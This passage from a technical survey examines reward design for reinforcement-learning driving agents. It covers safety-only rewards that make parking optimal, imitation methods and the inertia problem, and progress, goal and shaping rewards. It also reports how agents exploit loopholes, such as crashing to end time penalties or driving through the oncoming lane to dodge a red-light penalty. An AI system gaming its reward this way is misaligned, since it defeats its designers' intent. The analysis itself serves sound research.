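Driving scores higher than parking. But with λ set to zero, driving earns −0.01 and parking still earns 0, so parking scores higher even though the reward and the driver's skill are the same. Parking also scores higher if the designer raises the collision penalty from 1 to 10, because driving then earns 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05.

Imitation has an advantage over a plain reward for distance because it gives a policy equal credit for matching the human driver, whether the driver waits at a red light or sets off when it turns green.

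### Failure rates and distance in San Francisco

Lu and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 6.4 million ten-second segments. A separate model scored each segment by how likely a planner was to crash or nearly crash in it. They used these scores to train agents on all the segments, the hardest 10 per cent or the hardest 1 per cent. All other road users replayed their recorded movements.

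They compared BC-SAC with three other agents. BC used behaviour cloning alone. MGAIL also only imitated, but it learned while driving in the simulator. SAC used the reward alone, with the same network and settings as BC-SAC, so it is BC-SAC with λ set to zero. The distances below are shares of what the human driver covered, averaged over three training runs and measured in ordinary scenes:

| Agent | Trained on everything | Trained on hardest 10% | Trained on hardest 1% |
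|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| MGAIL | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| SAC | 78% | 71% | 76% |
| BC-SAC | 95% | 88% | 75% |

Adding imitation to the reward raised the distance by about 17 percentage points in the first two columns. It made no difference in the last column, although BC-SAC's result there had a standard deviation of 17 points across training runs. The hardest 1 per cent contains only 40,000 segments, so the agent had far fewer human examples of ordinary driving to copy.

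BC, MGAIL and BC-SAC failed least often in difficult scenes when they trained on the hardest 10 per cent. SAC did slightly better there after training on the hardest 1 per cent. The failure rates after training on the hardest 10 per cent were:

| Agent | Ordinary scenes | Hardest 1% of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| MGAIL | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| SAC | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| BC-SAC | 2.8% | 2.6% |

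BC-SAC was clearly the safest in the hardest scenes. In ordinary scenes, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC and went further, so the reward's benefit was limited to scenes where human examples are scarce. SAC drove least and failed most in ordinary scenes, so its slowness did not make it safer there.

Lu and colleagues also tried adding a reward for progress. A small one brought "significantly more progress without major regressions in safety metrics", so imitation had supplied only part of the incentive to drive. A large one made performance worse. In a separate test, they varied λ and found the fewest failures when neither imitation nor the reward dominated. They plotted how failures changed with λ, but not how distance did, so the comparison with SAC is the best evidence of how much imitation contributed to movement.

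### Why the agent slowed but did not stop

SAC covered 71 to 78 per cent of the human distance, much more than it should have if standing still is optimal under a safety-only reward. Lu and colleagues show that it swerved more than people do and accelerated and braked abruptly. They do not test why it kept going, but their set-up suggests several reasons.

The segments are short and usually start with the car in motion. A car that starts at 10 metres per second and slows by half a metre per second every second covers 75 metres in ten seconds, while a human driver who holds a steady 10 metres per second covers 100. The slowing car is still moving at 5 metres per second, and would stop after another ten seconds. A car driving at a steady 7.5 metres per second would also cover 75 per cent of the human's distance in a ten-second test, so the average distance cannot show whether SAC was slowing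 to a stop.

The discount factor of 0.92 also reduces the incentive to stop. The recordings have 15 steps per second. If the simulator used the same rate, a crash three seconds ahead was discounted to about 2 per cent of its full penalty. The replayed cars behind the agent gave it another reason to keep up with traffic.

The swerving suggests that SAC may also have failed to find the best policy under its reward. The study did not vary these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Agents with a safety-only reward also do not always slow down. Those in the Waymax paper drove much farther than the human drivers.

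### Imitation with the reward as a constraint

Zhang and colleagues, at the self-driving company Waabi, combined imitation with the binary safety-only reward in a different way. Their method, Reinforcing Traffic Rules (RTR), is based on finding the policy closest to human driving among all those with an expected return of at least zero. Flawless driving and staying parked both meet this constraint, and imitation then favours driving.

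In practice, Zhang and colleagues replace the constraint, which no imperfect driver could meet, with a fixed weight on the penalties. This makes the objective a weighted sum much like BC-SAC's. The trained RTR agents still collided 0.38 per cent of the time.

RTR differs more from BC-SAC in how it imitates human drivers. BC-SAC compares the policy's actions with human actions in the situations the human drivers faced. RTR lets the policy drive, then measures how far each car is from its recorded position at every step. A car that slows down therefore gets a growing penalty as it falls behind its recorded position.

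The recordings came from highways and lasted 20 seconds each, with 465 for training and 115 for testing. The researchers added constructed scenarios in which a scripted car cuts in or brakes hard. The policy under training drove all the other cars, so the car behind could learn to brake, unlike in replay. The table shows how often cars collided and how far they were from their recorded positions after five seconds:

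| Method | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Distance from recorded position | Collisions, constructed scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.23% | 56.9 m | 4.3% |
| Reward plus a speed term | 1.50% | 21.3 m | 7.0% |
| Behaviour cloning plus reward | 3.08% | 47.3 m | 4.5% |
| Imitation while driving, no reward | 0.89% | 5.0 m | 12.1% |
| RTR | 0.38% | 5.2 m | 3.6% |

The agents trained on the reward alone had the fewest collisions in ordinary traffic because they braked. Almost all of their 57-metre error was along the road, with less than a metre to the side. Zhang and colleagues write that the policy "naively decelerates to avoid infractions". Falling 57 metres behind in five seconds takes steady braking at about 4.6 metres per second squared, enough to slow a car from 108 to 26 km/h.

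This slowdown is much stronger than SAC's, and two differences in set-up could help explain why. If every car on a highway brakes together, the gaps between them hardly change and nobody gets hit from behind. The agents also had a longer horizon. With a discount factor of 0.79 and half-second steps, a crash five seconds ahead counted for 9 per cent of its penalty, compared with 0.2 per cent for BC-SAC at 15 steps per second. But the roads, algorithms and training data also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either difference.

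"Behaviour cloning plus reward" is Zhang and colleagues' own version of the BC-SAC approach. Its imitation barely hid the slowdown, reducing the error only from 57 to 47 metres. They explain that cloning trains the policy only on situations that the human drivers were in. Once the car drifts away from those, only the reward guides it, and the reward favours braking. RTR's form of imitation still applies after the car has drifted, which is probably why its cars kept pace.

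RTR was not very sensitive to the penalty weight. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 10, the cars' average error stayed between 5 and 6 metres. The kind of imitation mattered far more. In one test, they dropped the comparison with recorded positions and instead penalised the policy when its actions differed from those of a fixed model trained to imitate people. The error rose to 15 or 26 metres, depending on whether the penalty was added to the reward or directly to the training loss.

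### Self-play with a human anchor

Researchers who study self-play use the same kind of fixed model, which they call an anchor. They train it by behaviour cloning and freeze it, then train a new policy by self-play, with a penalty that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from the anchor's. They usually measure that difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The anchor produces action probabilities in every situation the cars reach, but these may be a poor guide in situations that no human driver was in.

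Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained an anchor on 30 minutes of human driving. Their reward was almost the reverse of a safety-only one, since it gave 1 point for reaching a goal and subtracted nothing for a crash. A car that crashed or left the road disappeared and lost its chance of the point. In tests in new scenes with replayed human drivers, the policy without an anchor collided 27 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the anchored policy.

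Cornelisse and colleagues scaled this up to 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, while using as little as 30 minutes of human data. The anchor was a weak driver, reaching its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 28 per cent of tests when it drove every vehicle and 37 per cent among replayed traffic. The self-play policies succeeded in about 97 per cent of tests, whether they were trained with the anchor or without it.

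The anchor's benefit was in how the cars drove. It cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent and made the remaining ones milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23 to 2 per cent. But departures from the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, and in the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the anchored policies were still at fault in 2 to 3 per cent of tests.

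More human data helped only a little. The at-fault rate was 1.4 per cent with 10 minutes of data, 0.6 per cent with 3 hours and 0.8 per cent with 30 hours. The difference between the 3-hour and 30-hour rates is well within the variation between training runs.

Cornelisse and colleagues rewarded their cars for reaching the goal, so parking was never optimal for a competent driver. Without the anchor to human driving, the cars rushed, and adding it slowed them down. Under a safety-only reward, imitation would have to speed the cars up instead, so the experiment does not show that half an hour of human driving can rescue such a reward.

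Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, come closer to that test. They trained cars by self-play on 10,000 recorded scenes while pedestrians and cyclists replayed their movements. Their anchor was a larger model of human traffic that could see the whole scene. In some runs they removed the reward for reaching a goal and kept only the penalties and the anchor. Realism is a score for how closely the simulated traffic resembles human driving, and the error is the average distance from the recorded positions in the best of several simulations:

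| Training signal | Realism | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward and penalties | 0.70 | 14.4 m |
| Goal reward, penalties and anchor | 0.73 | 4.1 m |
| Penalties and anchor | 0.74 | 4.7 m |

The cars evidently kept driving without the goal reward. If a human driver travels at 10 metres per second for eight seconds, a car that stands still is on average 40 metres away from the driver, so an error of 4.7 metres makes widespread stopping unlikely. Chang and colleagues conclude that goals are unnecessary with the anchor. They did not report a run with penalties alone, so it is unclear how much stopping the anchor prevented. Still, this is good evidence that imitation can replace a progress reward among vehicles that react.

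This result seems inconsistent with the 15 to 26 metres of error that Zhang and colleagues measured with a fixed imitation model and penalties. The two studies used different roads and measured error differently, but the quality of the imitation model probably also explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on a few hours of highway driving, and they attribute their poor result to its errors.

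Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding each action by the logarithm of the probability that the anchor gave it. Combined with the goal reward and penalties but without the KL penalty, this raised the error to 21 metres. They suggest that human driving is too varied for such a reward to give a clear signal. Rewarding predictable actions could also favour standing still. A car that has stopped will almost certainly still be stopped a fifth of a second later, so it can earn close to the maximum of zero at every step. A moving driver has many plausible next actions, and if the anchor gives the chosen one a probability of 0.2, the car loses about 1.6 points at that step. Chang and colleagues do not say whether their cars stood still.

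### Situations missing from the data

Lu and colleagues designed BC-SAC so that imitation and the reward both guide the policy in familiar situations, while the policy relies mainly on the reward in unfamiliar ones, where human examples are scarce. This is sensible if the danger is a collision, because the reward penalises collisions directly. But in an unfamiliar situation where other drivers can brake, a safety-only reward trains the policy to stop and stay there.

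Unfamiliar situations also tend to be riskier, which lowers the value of driving further. Suppose that at a junction with a broken traffic light, the policy's crash risk is 0.04 instead of 0.01, and the imitation gain is 0.01 instead of 0.05 because few recordings show anything similar. Driving on is then worth −0.03 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent would score highest by stopping at this junction permanently, even though it drives normally on every ordinary street.

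A human driver would also slow down there, and might stop, but would eventually edge forward because they still want to get home. Waiting longer never lowers the agent's reward, so the agent has no incentive to edge forward.

An average over many ordinary scenes can easily hide this. An agent that covers the full human distance in 95 per cent of scenes and stands still in the rest has the same average as an agent that covers 95 per cent of it in every scene. BC-SAC's 95 per cent could come from either pattern, or from a mixture.

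### How imitation can itself teach a car to stop

An agent can also learn to stand still from imitation, without any reward. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) named this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their agents learned to drive in CARLA by copying a rule-based driver with full knowledge of the scene. The agents received a camera image, their own speed and a command such as "turn right". Some stopped at a light or behind a car and then failed to start moving again.

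The cause is a misleading pattern in the recordings. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames per second. The driver stays still in about 299 of the 300 frames and sets off in one. A network that ignores the light and learns "if the speed is zero, stay still" is right in 99.7 per cent of these frames, so learning what the light means would barely reduce its error. A car driven by this network therefore stays still once it has stopped.

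*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes the general mechanism. A cloned policy can rely on something that merely accompanies the expert's action instead of what causes it. It then makes few errors on recordings, even ones it wasn't trained on, but fails when its own actions determine what happens next.

Codevilla and colleagues trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and measured the share of episodes that failed because the car had stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out. That share rose with the amount of data, because each extra hour contained more of the same waiting and few new situations.

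To remedy this, they also made the network predict the car's speed from the image. This encouraged it to look for visual signs of whether the car should be moving, such as a clear road or a green light. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but only from 54 to 56 per cent in moderate traffic. Some cars still got stuck, and Codevilla and colleagues say speed prediction is not a final solution.

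*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tackles inertia and collisions together, on the grounds that curing inertia by speeding the car up may cause crashes. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) still found that a car with inertia remains stationary whenever its speed is close to zero. A reliable but expensive remedy is to let the learner drive and ask an expert for the right action in each situation it reaches. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that a remedy for one instance of the problem works for another, and the problem remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

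Reinforcement learning should help in principle. Lu and colleagues argue that an agent that experiences the results of its own actions is less likely to rely on misleading patterns. But this only corrects mistakes that the reward penalises. Under a safety-only reward, a car that stays stopped at a green light loses nothing if the driver behind waits, so training gives it no reason to move. In log replay, the car behind may drive into it, and the agent then learns to set off, but only to avoid the collision.

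In the BC-SAC objective, the imitation term therefore favours driving while the car is moving, and this outweighs the small crash risk. But once a car with the inertia problem has stopped, imitation may favour staying stopped, as the reward already does. An anchor in self-play can have the same weakness, because a model that has learned that stopped cars stay stopped will not penalise a car for staying parked.

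### The case for doing it on purpose

A defender of BC-SAC could reply that this is not a flaw, because Lu and colleagues designed the reward to work alongside imitation, which was meant to supply good driving. On this view, it is unfair to remove imitation from the objective and then criticize the reward for making parking optimal.

The reply is right about the objective as a whole, because with enough imitation, driving scores higher than parking in familiar scenes. This fits the experiments, in which BC-SAC, RTR and the anchored agents of Chang and colleagues all drove. Combining imitation with a safety reward also produced the fewest failures in the hard scenes where imitation alone did badly.

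But the designer never states the value of progress. In BC-SAC, that value depends on how often people drive in the recordings, how well the policy already imitates them and how much weight imitation has. That weight is hard to determine because Lu and colleagues make one imitation update for every eight reward updates, with a separate learning rate for each kind, and they found these settings by trial and error. A designer who changes the data or the collision penalty could strengthen the incentive to stop without noticing.

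Imitation can instead be an explicit term in the reward, which makes its weight relative to safety visible. In *Physics-informed Imitative Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Driving*, Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2024) give their agent 1 point for each step it is within 20 centimetres of the human driver's recorded position, and subtract 2 for leaving the road and 10 for a collision. A collision therefore cancels ten steps of accurate following, and a car that stays parked after the human has driven off earns nothing. Among IDM traffic, the agent covered about 102 per cent of the distance the human drove. The drawback is that it gets no credit for taking a different path, even a good one half a metre to the left.

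Lu and colleagues list progress as a natural addition to their reward, and they found in a test that a small amount helped. Leaving it out is defensible as long as the reward is combined with imitation. A team that copies only the reward, because it is short and looks complete, gets an agent like the one that covered 71 to 78 per cent of the distance in replay, or the one that fell 57 metres behind in five seconds on the highway.

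## Rewards that pay for progress, and their loopholes

The obvious fix for a safety-only reward is to also reward the car for making progress. In the running example, where each trip has a 1 in 100 chance of a crash with a penalty of 1, a reward of just over 0.01 per completed trip makes driving worth more than staying parked. Defining progress is harder. Designers have tried rewarding distance, speed, waypoints, destinations and time saved, but an agent can earn each of these rewards in ways the designer did not want.

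### Distance and speed

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, an early example on a real road, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) rewarded distance. They taught a small electric car to follow a 250-metre lane using one camera, with a safety driver on board. They describe it as the first real car driven by a deep reinforcement-learning agent. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over. Ignoring discounting, the return was therefore the distance the car covered before the intervention.

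Under this reward, the car receives something for every metre it drives and nothing while parked. An intervention carries no penalty, but the car stops receiving reward. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Kendall and colleagues used, all future driving at a steady speed is worth ten times the reward for one step, so an intervention can never lose the car more than that.

On that road, a car that held a straight course needed an intervention every 23 metres. After 35 training episodes, which took 37 minutes, the learned policy averaged 143 metres between interventions. After only 11 episodes, a version that first compressed the camera images drove the whole road without an intervention.

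Kendall and colleagues note that the agent may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain, because it gets the same reward for an easy metre as for a hard one. The reward also ignores the destination, so laps of an empty car park would earn as much as a trip of the same length across town. Neither problem could appear in their experiment, which used a single road. Nor could speeding, because the episode ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h.

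The clearest test of adding progress to a safety-only reward comes from *V-Max*, which trained agents in the same way on three rewards. The first subtracts 1 for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light. The second also pays 0.2 for every step in which the car moves forward along its route, and subtracts 0.6 when it is off the route. The third adds 0.5 for each comfortable step and up to 0.3 for speed, and subtracts 0.6 for speeding. Among replayed traffic, the averages over three training runs were:

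| Reward | Distance, as a share of the human driver's | Collisions | Off-road | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 79% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 57 |
| With progress | 165% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 50 |
| With progress, speed and comfort | 200% | 2.5% | 1.1% | 35 |

Rewarding progress doubled the distance the agents drove without making them crash more often. Collisions fell slightly, but by not much more than the variation between runs. Adding a speed bonus increased the distance further, but also led to more collisions. It also produced the least comfortable driving of the three rewards, although it was the only one that rewarded comfort. The paper suggests that comfort was hard to learn and that the stronger incentive to drive fast outweighed it.

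The formula for the speed bonus probably contains a misprint. It multiplies 0.3 by the larger of 1 and the car's speed as a fraction of the limit, which would give a stationary car the full bonus. Using the smaller of the two would make sense and would fit the faster driving in the results.

The progress term has its own loophole, because it gives the same 0.2 whether the car advances two metres or a centimetre. A crawling car would earn as much reward as a fast one, with less risk. The agents in the experiment did not crawl, perhaps because a replayed car would have hit them from behind. If the other cars could brake, the same reward might produce a very slow driver.

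### Destinations and deadlines

Rewarding only arrival removes the incentive to crawl forever or drive in circles. In *Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving*, Agarwal, de Beaucorps and de Charette (2021) trained agents on empty CARLA streets, giving them 1 point for reaching a goal in time and nothing for anything else. A car that stays parked therefore scores lower than one that arrives in time.

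Early in training, the agent almost never reaches the goal, and until it does, every behaviour scores 0. Agarwal and colleagues therefore started with a goal one metre away. They moved it a metre further after each success and a metre closer after each failure, until the agent could drive 100 metres. They also trained separate policies for going straight, turning left and turning right. The trained agents reached goals 100 metres away in 82 to 90 per cent of tests, depending on the training schedule. Agents trained without moving the goal closer after failures succeeded in 2 per cent of tests.

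The agents did little more than the reward required. They had 40 seconds to cover 100 metres, which takes an average of 9 km/h, and they drove at 10.5 km/h. They also cut corners, since the reward did not depend on lane position. Agarwal and colleagues regard this as an advantage over rewards that tie the car to the centre of its lane, though they concede that cutting corners breaks the rules of the road.

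A goal reward can also work in traffic. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. The goal is the place where the recorded human driver was at the end of nine seconds. One network of about 50,000 parameters, small by current standards, drove up to 64 vehicles in each scene. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* reports these averages for 10,000 scenes that the network had not trained on:

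- 99.8 per cent of vehicles reached their goals
- 0.44 per cent collided
- 0.31 per cent left the road

Episodes in that study continue after a crash, so a vehicle that collides once and still reaches its goal earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, more than the 0 it would earn by staying put. This loophole rewards a vehicle for bumping through a gap when it has no other way to arrive in time. The collision rate suggests that the trained vehicles seldom needed to do so.

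Recorded endpoints also reveal what the human driver did. *V-Max* shows scenes where the driver's last position is just before a traffic light or in the middle of a junction. An agent that aims for that point stops at the red light, or gives way to crossing traffic, without having learned to do either. The agents in *V-Max* follow routes that continue past the end of the recording.

### A cost for every step

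A small cost for every step can also make driving score higher than parking, but it opens a new loophole. Suppose each step costs 0.01, an episode lasts up to 150 steps and ends early if the car arrives or crashes, and a crash costs 1. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Arrive after 80 steps | −0.8 |
| Crash immediately | −1 |
| Arrive after 120 steps | −1.2 |
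| Wait until the episode ends | −1.5 |

With a penalty at every step, parking is now the worst choice, but crashing immediately is better than even a faultless drive of 120 steps, because a crash ends the episode and stops the penalties. Kendall and colleagues' car earned points as it drove, so it lost future points when an episode ended.

A skilled agent with a short trip would still drive to its goal. The risk of deliberate crashing is greatest for an agent that has not yet learned to reach the goal, and for one stuck in a long queue, where hitting the car ahead ends the episode with the least penalty.

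With discounting, the total penalty for waiting forever is 0.01/(1 − γ), which is exactly 1 when γ is 0.99, and the penalty for waiting 150 steps is 0.78. Crashing is then no longer better than waiting. But if the designer doubles the per-step penalty to 0.02 to get the car moving, the penalty for waiting 150 steps rises to 1.56, and crashing becomes the better choice again.

A designer can stop cars from crashing early to avoid the time penalty by making the crash penalty larger than the penalty for the longest possible wait, although a large crash penalty makes cars early in training more likely to stand still. Another option is to keep applying the time penalty to a crashed car for the steps that remain. The total penalty for an immediate crash is then 2.5 (1 for the crash and 1.5 for the remaining steps), so the car gains nothing by ending the episode. A bonus for arriving helps only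 cars that are able to reach their destination.

### Why shaping cannot repair the reward

Researchers often add small rewards along the way to help an agent learn, a practice called reward shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping never changes which policies are optimal. That guarantee is usually useful, but it also means this form of shaping cannot correct a reward whose optimal policy is wrong.

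The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a number that says how promising each state is. For a car, it could be the share of the route already behind it. Each move from a state s to the next state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Write Φ₀ for the potential at the start and Φₙ for the potential after n steps. The extra rewards over an episode, with their discounts, add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + (γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁) + … + (γⁿΦₙ − γⁿ⁻¹Φₙ₋₁) = γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀

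When the shaping rewards are summed over an episode, the potentials of all the states between the first and the last cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ₀ remains, where Φ₀ is the potential of the starting state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that every policy starting from the same state gets this same amount, so shaping cannot change how the policies rank.

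In the running example, with the potential Φ as the share of the route covered and no discounting, a car that completes the route gains 1 point along the way. It loses that point on the final step, when the potential drops from 1 to 0. A parked car gains and loses nothing, so driving is still worth −0.01 and parking 0.

Choosing a cleverer potential does not help. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the ranking of policies stays the same whether or not the potential is correct. Shaping can still help when driving already scores highest but the agent has not learned to do it, as with the agents that stopped even though they were rewarded for driving.

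If the potential is not zero at the end of the episode, the shaping term becomes a real progress reward. Suppose the episode stops when the car arrives and the designer never takes the point back. A car that completes the trip keeps its 1 point, and a car that crashes halfway keeps 0.5 and loses 1. The expected return from driving is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−0.5) = 0.985, compared with 0 for parking.

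Most authors treat failing to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode as a mistake. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this step as removing potential that no later transition will subtract. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) omits it on purpose, giving up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy in exchange for faster learning. Under a safety-only reward, that guarantee keeps parking optimal, so the designer needs to give it up, and omitting the step that textbook implementations include fixes the problem.

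The careless version is not a dependable fix, though, because a potential left over after 150 steps keeps only 22 per cent of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, and almost none with 0.92. A designer who wants the car to make progress should reward progress explicitly.

### Paying for the route

CaRL, the planner that Jaeger and colleagues built, does this with a single source of income. Its reward at each step is

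rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. The factors p lie between 0 and 1 and shrink when the car drives badly. T is a penalty of 1 for a collision or a red light and 0 otherwise. The factors used in CARLA are:

| Fault | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in oncoming lanes | 0 |
| Drifting from the lane centre | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
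| Speeding | falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Heading for a collision within one second | 0.5 |
| Uncomfortable acceleration, braking or turning | between 0.5 and 1 |

Under Roach's reward, a parked car could still get reward for its position. Here the factors only scale down the reward for moving, so a parked car gets none.

The total is also finite. The route is worth 100 points however long the car takes, so the car gains nothing by driving in circles or waiting for another red light. A collision ends the episode, so a car that crashes after 40 per cent of the route loses the remaining 60 points and receives a 1-point penalty. Leaving the road, missing a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route or standing still for over 90 seconds also ends the episode.

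Some loopholes remain possible. The factors for discomfort and for a near-collision reduce the reward for 500 steps, or 50 seconds. Without discounting, a car that has just braked too hard would get the most reward by stopping until the factor lapsed and then driving on. With CaRL's discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 500 steps later is worth less than 1 per cent as much, so driving on for a reduced reward is better. Jaeger and colleagues also rely on discounting to make the car drive faster, since the reward itself is the same for a fast trip and a slow one.

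They tested CaRL on the CARLA routes with staged hazards, where other traffic drives at up to 80 km/h:

| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach, original settings | reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% |

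PDM-Lite has an unfair advantage because it has access to the type of each upcoming hazard. CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did. CaRL's most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by cars that ran red lights.

Much of the result comes from training at a larger scale. After 10 million steps of driving, agents with this reward and CaRL's wider view of the road had a driving score of 31. With 300 million steps and a mini-batch 16 times as large, the score was 64. The larger run took a week on one machine with eight graphics processors.

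Simple rewards had succeeded on empty roads, as in Kendall and colleagues' experiment, but researchers reported that they failed in traffic and usually responded by adding more terms. CaRL's reward works in dense traffic even though it gives positive reward for only one thing, so simplicity cannot have been the whole problem. Training was probably part of it, since CaRL's reward beat Roach's only with larger mini-batches.

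The safety-only reward is also simple, but it doesn't reward progress along the route. CaRL's reward is arguably not all that simple, since it has five factors and six ways to end an episode. The *V-Max* comparison shows the effect of rewarding progress more clearly, because it added little besides a progress term to a safety-only reward, and the distance doubled.

### A bonus for surviving

nuPlan exposed a gap in CaRL's reward. Its scenes always last 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner. Once the car has collected all 100 points, it has almost nothing left to lose in a crash. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents rushed to make progress and took less care to avoid collisions.

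Their solution was to pay the car for every step it survives:

new reward = (1 − s) × rₜ + s × 100/N

N is the number of steps in the scene, 150, and s is 0.6. A car now earns 0.4 points per step just for staying safe, and the most it can earn in total is still 100.

This brings back some of the original flaw. Ignoring discounting, a car that stands still safely for the whole scene earns 60 points. A car that drives perfectly earns 100, but a car that crashes halfway through the route and the scene earns about 50. Standing still is no longer optimal, but it still earns more than driving for an agent that usually crashes early. CaRL nevertheless learned to drive in nuPlan, where the car is often already moving at speed when a scene begins and half the training episodes used replayed traffic.

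Jaeger and colleagues' other nuPlan reward, which adds up the parts of the benchmark's own score, did even better. After a billion steps, the agent trained with it scored 93.9 in replay traffic and 93.1 in reactive traffic, ahead of the rule-based PDM-Closed in both.

### Self-play with goals

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) uses goal rewards in Gigaflow, where every vehicle learns at once. Each map has up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, which travel to random destinations, often through several waypoints. The reward function rewards them for reaching these goals and keeping to the lane, and penalises collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration.

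The reward weights differ between road users, and each has access only to its own. As a result, some drive cautiously and others run red lights. This variety may also help settle stand-offs, because two cars meeting at a narrow gap no longer have identical incentives, and the one with the smaller penalty for collisions can go first.

The vehicles drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days of training on one eight-processor machine. In a test where several motorway lanes narrowed to one, they at first left their lanes and crashed. After about 90 million kilometres, all of them got through reliably. When another vehicle blocked the road, the finished policy could turn back or circle the block to find another way.

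Trained without any human driving data, the policy beat the best specialised planners on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It collided 187 times in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of those collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 in reactive traffic, slightly above CaRL's best result, but it had trained on about a thousand times as many steps as CaRL.

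In a longer simulation, the vehicles averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. This is weak evidence of how they would drive among people, because every other road user was a copy of the same policy with its reward weights set to favour safety. *Pictura* (2026), a later simulator for self-play, keeps the rewards for waypoints and goals and varies most of the reward weights in the same way.

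### The way round a red light

Sisask and colleagues' attempt to reproduce Gigaflow in Tartu shows what can go wrong with such a reward. Its terms are listed below, where v is the vehicle's speed in metres per second and each C is a weight between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each vehicle and each term:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle | −C × (1 + 0.1v) |
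| Hitting the edge of the road | −C × (1 + 0.1v) |
| Crossing a red stop line | −C |
| Each step of hard acceleration, braking or cornering | up to −0.01 |
| Each step near the lane centre | up to about 0.0002 |
| Each step pointing along the lane | up to about 0.00006 |
| Each step at 2.5 m/s or more along the lane | up to 0.00025 |

A vehicle can have up to eight waypoints, worth 2 points in total. If it instead parks neatly in its lane for 40 seconds, it earns at most about 0.11 points from the two lane terms. That is less than half the value of one waypoint, so the lane terms are too small to make parking attractive.

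With some weights, a vehicle can also increase its total reward by crashing. A collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 2 points when the collision weight C is 1, but only 0.2 when C is 0.1. A vehicle with C = 0.1 therefore gains if the collision gets it to one more waypoint. Vehicles with a collision weight below 0.5 also stay in the simulation after hitting another vehicle, so they can keep collecting rewards.

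The unintended loophole was at traffic lights. The simulator represents a light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and penalises vehicles that cross it while it is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so some vehicles avoided the penalty by using that lane to drive around the line and collect waypoints on the far side of the junction.

Sisask and colleagues found this behaviour in about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected in CARLA. They had set every weight to its maximum for these tests, so the behaviour was not simply the result of a low weight on red lights. In most of the other violations, the light changed after the car had crossed the line but before it was fully in the junction, which CARLA counts as an offence and their own simulator does not.

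Stop signs were a simpler case, because the reward did not include them. The Tartu map does not distinguish them from yield signs, and Sisask and colleagues did not want cars to stop at every yield sign. Of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, 62 per cent happened when the car had no one to give way to. In 24 per cent, the car stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place. In the other 14 per cent, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

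They propose a further penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car used to get there. Gigaflow ran very few red lights in CARLA, and they can't explain the difference, because as far as they know its lights and penalties worked in much the same way. They also haven't found a general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line, and suggest that the car may have to learn this from human drivers.

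## How much a collision should cost, and how to test a reward

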